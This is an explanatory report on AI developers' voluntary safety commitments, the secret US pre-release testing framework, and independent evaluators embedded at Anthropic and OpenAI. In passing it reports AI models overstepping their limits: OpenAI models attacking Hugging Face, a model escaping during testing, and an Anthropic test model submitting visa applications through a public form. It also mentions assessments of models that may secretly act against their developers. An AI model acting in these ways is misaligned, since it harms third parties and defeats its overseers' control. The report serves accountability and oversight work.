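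| Google: explain who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kept five months late | Journalists and campaigners kept asking | Bad press, a letter from 60 lawmakers |
| Anthropic: stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons | Kept since May 2025 | Anthropic announced it | The cost of the protections |
| Anthropic: pause if it could not control the risks | Openly rewritten | Anthropic announced it | Lost trust |
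| OpenAI: extra protections for High models | Disputed | A watchdog read the safety report | Bad press, and possible fines if the state finds a violation |

Companies tended to keep the pledges that did not slow them down much. A framework takes staff time to write, and Anthropic found its filters affordable. But a company can't use the same computing power for both alignment research and its products, and if it paused, it could lose its place among the leading developers. The food companies likewise switched to cage-free eggs far more often than they adopted the costlier standards for chickens.

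Publicity still seems to have had some effect. Three large companies finished their frameworks just before the Paris deadline, and Google named its testers after months of questions. Anthropic offered regular risk reports when it gave up its promise to pause. A company abandoning a private promise would have had less reason to offer the public anything in return. These cases do not prove that publicity was the cause, because nobody knows how AI developers have treated similar private promises.

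Publicity also makes it easier to notice when a company delivers less than it promised. In September 2026 Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they gave the evaluators less access than Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord of 2026, without mentioning Altman's pledge. It has called them a first phase, so it could still widen the evaluators' access.

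## What happens when AI safety commitments are kept from the public?

Since August 2026, AI developers have been able to make a safety commitment to the US government on terms the public cannot read. They can give the government a new model to test before release, and neither side has to disclose this. Developers have also made promises within their trade association and, reportedly, in private conversations, and people now disagree about what some of those promises were.

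### The executive order

President Trump set up the testing programme on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test results to decide whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that would also get it early.

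The order is public, but its wording leaves open how much access the government gets before a model is released. It provides access for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, who may get it weeks before the public does. CBS News and other outlets described this as up to 30 days before release, which many readers will have taken to mean public release. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer could give officials a model on Monday, send it to its partners on Tuesday and still comply with the wording. The framework may be stricter, but only people who have read it know whether it is.

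### The government stops publishing its test results

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo relayed the story in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, had tested models with the developers' cooperation and told the public about their capabilities. It was expected to keep testing them internally.

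The pause has continued. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had started asking why. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more of the attention and money it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent leader.

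CAISI's reports were one of the few sources outside developers' control that provided evidence about unreleased models. A report could show that a developer had submitted a model for testing, and roughly what the testers had found, even if their agreement with the developer stayed secret.

### A framework for invited companies

On 3 August an official said that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House showed it to invited companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, along with some smaller companies. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download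 and run, were mostly left out of the talks.

Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Semafor reported that officials at the same meeting told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

Some of the contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one important exemption. A legal brief, Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), collects other details from the press. A covered model is reportedly a closed one with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, though the framework apparently doesn't clearly define either part. During a 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs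 everyone who uses it, and the developer would have to restrict its employees' access.

If these reports are accurate, developers are promising to give up something valuable. A company that loses the use of its best model for a month cannot easily improve it or use it to build the next one. But the reports come from people who attended briefings and could have misunderstood them or left out important exceptions.

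### What can an outsider establish?

OpenAI is the easiest participant to study because it has identified itself. Sam Altman announced in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News.

| Question | What outsiders have | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI take part? | Altman's statement | The statement is probably enough |
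| What did it promise? | The executive order and leaks | The framework, and any separate agreement about Astra |
| Did it keep its promise? | Altman's word that the process was "productive" | The dates of access, what the testers found and what OpenAI did about it |

Altman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI took part, because officials would know if it were false. There is no such evidence for most other developers. A company that attended the August briefing may have decided not to join. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, but officials had not yet finished the framework.

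Even a leak might not reveal a broken promise. If OpenAI had publicly promised 30 days of testing, evidence that officials had Astra for only 12 days would prove a breach, but under the secret framework, 12 days may be what both sides agreed to. If the testers found a dangerous flaw that OpenAI did not fix, the public would learn of it only if OpenAI, the government or somebody with inside knowledge disclosed it.

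The government is much better placed than the public to hold developers to private commitments. It knows the terms, can test the model, and can put pressure on a developer that breaks its word, which gives developers good reasons to keep these promises. But the administration also wants American companies to stay ahead of China's, so it may be reluctant to announce that one of them has released a dangerous model.

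The same order led to a second programme, GOLD EAGLE, which the administration announced on 14 July. It is a clearinghouse through which AI companies help the government find and fix software flaws. According to Protect Democracy's brief, the announcement did not disclose the companies involved, the terms on which they had joined or the programme's legal basis.

### The lawsuit over the framework

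On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian government in the United States, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four agencies for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme. It made the same requests about GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) argues that the public needs these records to judge whether officials are treating companies fairly, particularly since some AI companies may have financial ties to the president's political interests.

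The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director answered that it would need more than 20 days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It wanted a quick answer because Congress was debating the law GOLD EAGLE relies on, and California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

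In its brief, Protect Democracy pointed out that the executive order classifies only the cyberattack tests. It also quoted a White House official who told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By that account, the administration was choosing to keep the framework private.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Its reply of 30 October covered 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and it withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list that came with the reply:

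| Records | Pages | Main reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law protecting shared cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | The confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

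The government claimed that releasing the records it withheld on security grounds could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption applies only to classified information. The official may have been wrong or may have meant only part of the framework, or the government may have classified the document later.

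The 28 messages on the list cleared trusted partners to use a covered model before its release, so the government must have treated at least one model as covered. The earliest message predates the framework by more than a month, so officials were choosing who got early access before they had finished writing the rules. The government cited the draft executive order as its only record of the scheme's legal authority. The list includes nothing described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Those terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them.

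Protect Democracy may not learn who joined even if it wins. When it narrowed its request in September, it still asked about the trusted partners but no longer asked generally for the names of participating developers. It might still learn some of those names from the addresses on the messages. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November.

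### How much needs to be secret?

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its cyberattack tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid a review. Criminals could also learn which attacks officials consider possible. A list of trusted partners would show thieves where to find copies of an unreleased model, perhaps at a company with weaker defences than the developer's. Developers may also be more candid with testers if they know embarrassing results will stay private, as the nuclear industry's inspectors have long argued.

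These arguments support keeping the tests and the partners secret, but they are less convincing for the rest of the framework. In Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the tests should not help attackers. He argues that the government could still publish its definition of a covered model and the criteria it uses. Without these, he says, people may suspect favouritism whenever the government approves or blocks a model. A developer that passed a demanding review would get little credit for it.

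More than 25 organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, made a similar request in September. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they ask the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, though they accept that it may need to withhold some portions. They also argue that Congress needs to see the framework to turn any of it into law.

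The case for publishing the definition is particularly strong. Developers have the most to gain from exploiting a loophole in it, and the White House has already shown the framework to the biggest of them. However, a foreign spy could use the procedures for guarding a model during a review to plan a theft. An official could remove those passages and release the rest, but the government says it cannot reasonably separate out any part of the 60 pages. A court may accept this, since American judges usually defer to the government on national security.

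The administration has been more open about the White House Accord. On 3 December it announced deadlines for some of the signers' promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Would a company join a programme it has not read about?

After the August briefing, people in the industry worried that companies that had not seen the framework would know too little about it to volunteer for a review, Semafor reported. A company that joins without seeing the framework could find that it has to lock its engineers out of a model just before an important launch.

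The executive order partly addresses this worry, because any developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. But a small company may hesitate to draw officials' attention to a model before it knows what they can ask for. Larger competitors already know this, so OpenAI can plan its next launch around a review, while a start-up with an equally capable model has to guess what officials can ask for. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes this as a benefit to the biggest developers, and the coalition makes the same complaint.

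The number of companies affected may be small. Few start-ups can afford to train a model capable enough to be covered, and those that release open models are reportedly exempt. But because the list of participants is secret, outsiders can't tell whether companies are choosing not to participate.

### Is the scheme really voluntary?

The scheme is voluntary on paper, and the executive order bars officials from using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that the scheme was too weak, because the government could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules", as Forlini reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite complaint, telling Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed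 doors.

Anthropic's experience supports Thierer's view. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led it to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The department relied on export controls, which it had never used in this way. It first let only undisclosed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to partners the government had vetted.

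These events happened before the framework existed, so they don't show that officials have forced anyone to join it. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer will remember that the government can take its product off the market within hours, and may well conclude that refusing is too risky.

The administration no longer calls one kind of cooperation voluntary. In October its AI task force said companies must report and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Anthropic had just told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The task force mentioned no penalties for companies that fail to report.

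This dispute affects what anyone can learn from the programme. Even if developers cooperated fully with the secret reviews, that would be weak evidence that private promises work, because they may have cooperated only for fear of export controls.

### What did developers promise Britain?

The American framework at least exists in writing. In Britain, the public has had to rely mainly on politicians' accounts of what developers promised the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

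In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A company could arguably give priority access by letting British researchers use a model on the day of its release, before other researchers. Sunak's announcement that November, after the AI summit at Bletchley Park, came closer to promising access before release, but did not specify how long Britain's AI Safety Institute would have with each model.

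The following April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not provided such access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. He could have been excusing a broken promise or explaining why Anthropic had not made a firm one.

The developers also have a reasonable defence, since the institute was only a few months old and still hiring staff and setting up secure systems, which would make any company right to hesitate before giving it an unreleased model. In June 2024 Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, which suggests that practical problems explained at least part of the delay.

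The developers did less at first than the British government had led people to expect. But Sunak had an incentive to describe their commitments generously, because he wanted the summit to look like a success. The companies also benefited from his description, and had little reason to correct it until someone accused them of breaking their commitments.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The public knows who signed the agreement and broadly what it covers, but the association has not published the full text.

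Private sharing makes sense for this kind of information. If a developer discovers a trick that makes chatbots give instructions for building a weapon, its competitors need to know so that they can protect their own models, but publishing the trick would help people who want the weapon. Companies may also share with each other safety research that their lawyers would not let them publish, because a competitor is less likely than a journalist to use it in an embarrassing story.

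The association could publish the rules without revealing any vulnerability. Readers would then know whether members must share what they find or may choose not to, how quickly they must act, and whether they face consequences for keeping quiet. While the rules are private, critics cannot tell whether the agreement imposes real duties or mainly provides good publicity, and supporters cannot prove that the duties are real.

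The members may also find it hard to check on each other. Companies in a price-fixing cartel could compare sales figures, because they all had sales, but a developer that receives no warnings from a competitor cannot tell whether the competitor found nothing or hid what it found. It might learn the truth later if it emerges that both companies knew about the same flaw. Until then, each developer has a commercial reason to delay warning the others, since admitting to a serious flaw shortly before a launch could help its competitors.

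### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The least formal of these cases has no agreed text. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests. This surprised some people who follow AI safety, who said the company's leaders had privately assured people that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They worried that a more capable model would make other developers hurry to catch up.

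Others disputed that this had been a promise. They said Anthropic's leaders had described a general wish to avoid speeding up the race, which left them free to release a better model if they thought it was worthwhile.

Anthropic's public writing gives each side some support. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said it had held back the first version of Claude and had begun to release the model once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Someone who had read this could easily have taken a private remark as a commitment. But in the same essay Anthropic argued that it needed to work with the most advanced models to make them safe, and it never publicly promised to stay behind its competitors.

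The reported assurance would be difficult to apply even if everyone agreed on its wording. A model can be better than its competitors at writing and worse at mathematics, or equally capable but much cheaper. Depending on the measure, Claude 3 might count as pushing the frontier or as catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI may also have had a stronger model that it had not yet released.

The uncertainty is unfair to both sides. People who chose to work for Anthropic or support it because of such an assurance can't prove it was given. If the leaders never gave one, they can't prove that either. A short email at the time stating what Anthropic would and would not release would have protected both sides.

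## How can outsiders get assurance without seeing everything?

A company can give outsiders assurance about a voluntary commitment by publishing its name, the text of its promise and an outside checker's verdict, while showing the sensitive evidence only to the checker. Financial audits work similarly. An auditor reads a company's invoices and publishes an opinion on the accounts, but the invoices stay private. The US nuclear operators' institute did part of this, naming its members but keeping its grades secret. The US government's framework for testing AI models is unpublished, and the public does not see its terms or the results.

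In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows more to outside evaluators and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluators instead of Anthropic.

### What a checker needs

A checker needs to see records and talk to the people who made them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. For one review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, none of which were public. The interviews matter because a checker can only request documents it knows about, and employees may mention others.

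The checker also needs enough time. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators made these admissions themselves.

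Giving a checker access is risky for a company because attackers can target the checker. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Even so, the risk gives a developer good reason to make checkers work in the developer's offices and on the developer's computers.

A company that chooses and pays its checker can replace one that reports bad news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central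 fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

The researchers made all these changes at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Deciding whether an AI model might deceive its developers takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so a biased checker probably has more room to be lenient.

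AI evaluators have no central fund. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the leading developers.

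An assessor that refuses payment can still have an incentive to please the company it assesses. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no fee for the six-week assessment it is carrying out at OpenAI, but it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access. The two sides have not settled the details of that return, and OpenAI may well have read the first report by the time they do.

Finally, a checker has to be able to publish what it finds. Companies usually ask to remove some passages first. Readers can't judge those passages, but a checker that has seen the full text can. When Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it gave METR (2026) the unredacted version, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria. This works only if the company can't also remove the checker's criticism of the redactions.

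### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signers agreed that a company developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

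1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

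Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review points out that it sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor or how an auditor should test the controls. The companies do not have to publish the auditors' reports, so the public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed.

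The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company will do | Does it have to announce this? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | No |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
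| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | No |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | No |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, but a company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it very little to do and still meet the deadline. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is weaker still. Reuters quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting, so a company that missed it could say that it had tried.

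### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more detailed. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and six METR employees had started by 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

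Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds details of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally share these details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

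Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they covered, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. A favourable review from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

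Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

Another difference is the number of reviewers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. His concern is reasonable, since the records of a single incident at OpenAI overwhelmed three investigators. However, his firm sells security services and might benefit if developers hired more outsiders.

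### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 cover narrower questions. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, has six staff working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly act against their developers. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is working mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

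The assessors can see things outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. But OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

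OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. If Apollo can't find a record of this, it can't report that the system was off, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

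Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The public knows least about these models, and a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July, may well be one of them. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, so at least some people outside OpenAI's management will see it.

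OpenAI lets both organisations describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research calls this essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then give a favourable verdict less weight if OpenAI refused an important request.

Even so, researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding on its main question, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

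thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will examine whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo could complete its work successfully without anyone checking whether OpenAI gave alignment research the 20% of computing power it promised in 2023.

### The Paris Call

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with six countries. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outsiders test their models "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A similar phrase in the Seoul commitments made it hard to show that Google had broken its promise of outside testing. The Paris signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

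Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. The table compares these two pledges with the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Arrangement | What is public | Who checks | Who can block publication | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signers, text and deadlines | An auditor that the company chooses | The company, which has no duty to publish | No set penalty |
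| METR at Anthropic | Main terms and METR's conclusions | Six METR staff | Nobody can veto the conclusions, but Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information | METR can tell the public |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Main terms and the assessors' reports | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal models | Assessors can report limits on their work, but none is checking OpenAI's commitments |
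| Paris Call | Signers and broad promises | Outside testers "where appropriate" | No common rule reported | No penalty reported |

### How thorough was the audit?

Two companies can both call themselves audited even if one gave its auditor a week with a finished model and the other gave a year with its staff and records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell such audits apart. At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time with limited access, much as the better outside evaluations already do. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors more access and cover more of the company. At Level 4, auditors would check continuously, using methods designed to withstand deliberate deception, so that even countries that distrust each other could rely on the results in a treaty.

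Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI's short, narrow assessments look closest to Level 1. METR's broader access at Anthropic probably goes further, but METR still depends on Anthropic to keep honest records.

An assurance level describes how much confidence people can place in an auditor's verdict, not whether the verdict was favorable. An auditor could work at Level 3 and conclude with great confidence that a company's safety controls were very poor. If companies advertised the level without the verdict, customers could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

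Standards for auditors would also help. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that because the White House Accord does not define independence, an evaluator could help design a company's controls and then judge them. An evaluator could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of its assessment, and customers might still take a good report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants evaluators to disclose their commercial relationships, explain their methods and accept independent reviews of their work.

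Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. Brundage leads a non-profit that promotes AI auditing but doesn't sell audits. These interests are a reason to check their arguments, but anyone can read the Accord and see that it does not define independence.

### Could anyone check Anthropic's 14-day wait?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI more powerful. Amodei described this as an experiment. The promise looks easy to check because it includes a number and is short enough to remember.

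The public can check that Anthropic made the promise and whether it later changes the wording. It can also see when Anthropic releases a model, but that date is of little use because developers often use a model internally well before releasing it. An outsider could discover a breach only by luck, for example if Anthropic published a paper describing what its researchers had done with the model and when.

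Someone with internal records could find out much more, but would first have to settle when the 14 days begin. Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March and first lets employees use it on 5 March. The 14 days end on 15 March if counted from the end of training, and on 19 March if counted from first use. The person checking would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. An engineer who asks the model to fix a bug in a training program may be doing capabilities research, even if the fix takes five minutes.

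Next, the checker needs the logs that record who used the model and what for. Suppose staff and their AI agents give the model 10,000 tasks during the wait, nearly all of them safety tests, but 20 are capabilities research. If the checker reads 100 tasks chosen at random, each of the 20 has a 1% chance of being among them, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

Reading 1,000 tasks raises this to about 88%. Searching the logs for anyone on a capabilities team who had used the model would be quicker, but it would miss a safety researcher who used it to answer a colleague's question about capabilities, so the checker would also need to interview people on both teams. The checker also has to make sure the logs are complete, for example by comparing them with separate records of how much computing power the model used.

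METR's staff at Anthropic could do most of this, since they can publish findings about the company's practices as well as its models. They aren't allowed to see model architecture, which might hide the content of some tasks from them, but not necessarily who ran those tasks or when.

If METR then published only the sentence "Anthropic kept its promise", readers would not know how hard it had looked. A useful attestation would state:

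- which model it covered, and the dates and times at which the wait began and ended
- what METR counted as capabilities research
- whether METR searched all the logs or a sample, and how it tested whether they were complete
- how many employees it interviewed, and whether managers were present
- any exceptions, such as an engineer who used the model for two hours on 9 March before a manager noticed
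- what METR asked for but did not get, and what Anthropic removed from the statement

Anthropic could allow all of this without revealing how the model works. But if it had broken the promise, it would face no automatic penalty. California could act under SB 53 if the wait were part of Anthropic's published safety framework, but a promise made only in an essay by its chief executive would be much harder to enforce.

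### Employees who know about a breach

The engineer who used the model on 9 March knows about the breach even if METR misses it. An employee like this could save a checker weeks of searching by naming the day to look at. The checker could then compare the employee's account with the logs, which would also protect the company if the employee was mistaken or had a grudge.

Employees will report problems to outsiders only if they can speak privately. NDTV reports that METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff the day before Anthropic announced its terms. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to report a manager is unlikely to accept that condition.

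OpenAI's staff have another reason to be careful about talking to an assessor. thezvi reports that the company recently fired three safety researchers over how they allegedly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. The three had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They may have broken legitimate rules, and being fired gives them a motive to criticise OpenAI, but the firings may make their former colleagues more cautious whoever was right.

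SB 53 protects some employees who report to the authorities, but many people who work for AI developers have a lot of money at stake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. If California paid the same share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the employee would get at most $300,000. An engineer at a leading developer may own shares worth several times that. A written promise that the company will never take back shares from someone who speaks to an evaluator could therefore be worth more to that engineer than a reward.

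### Publishing the evidence later

Many secrets become less sensitive with time. Details of an unreleased model could help a competitor today but may be of little use once the company has replaced the model. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, already puts a time limit on secrecy. It generally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the maker is ready.

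AI developers could set a similar limit for the evidence they remove from evaluators' reports. For example, OpenAI could let Transluce publish its findings on an internal model a year after the assessment or when OpenAI releases the model, whichever comes first. Transluce could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report immediately, so that readers could later detect any changes to the text.

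This would come too late for people who had to decide whether to trust the model in its first months. But an evaluator that had been too lenient, or a company that had removed a passage only because it was embarrassing, would know that readers would eventually find out. Some information, such as a method for making a biological weapon, will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now and would have to stay secret. The company and the evaluator would need to agree on these exceptions before the work began, when neither knew what the evaluator would find.
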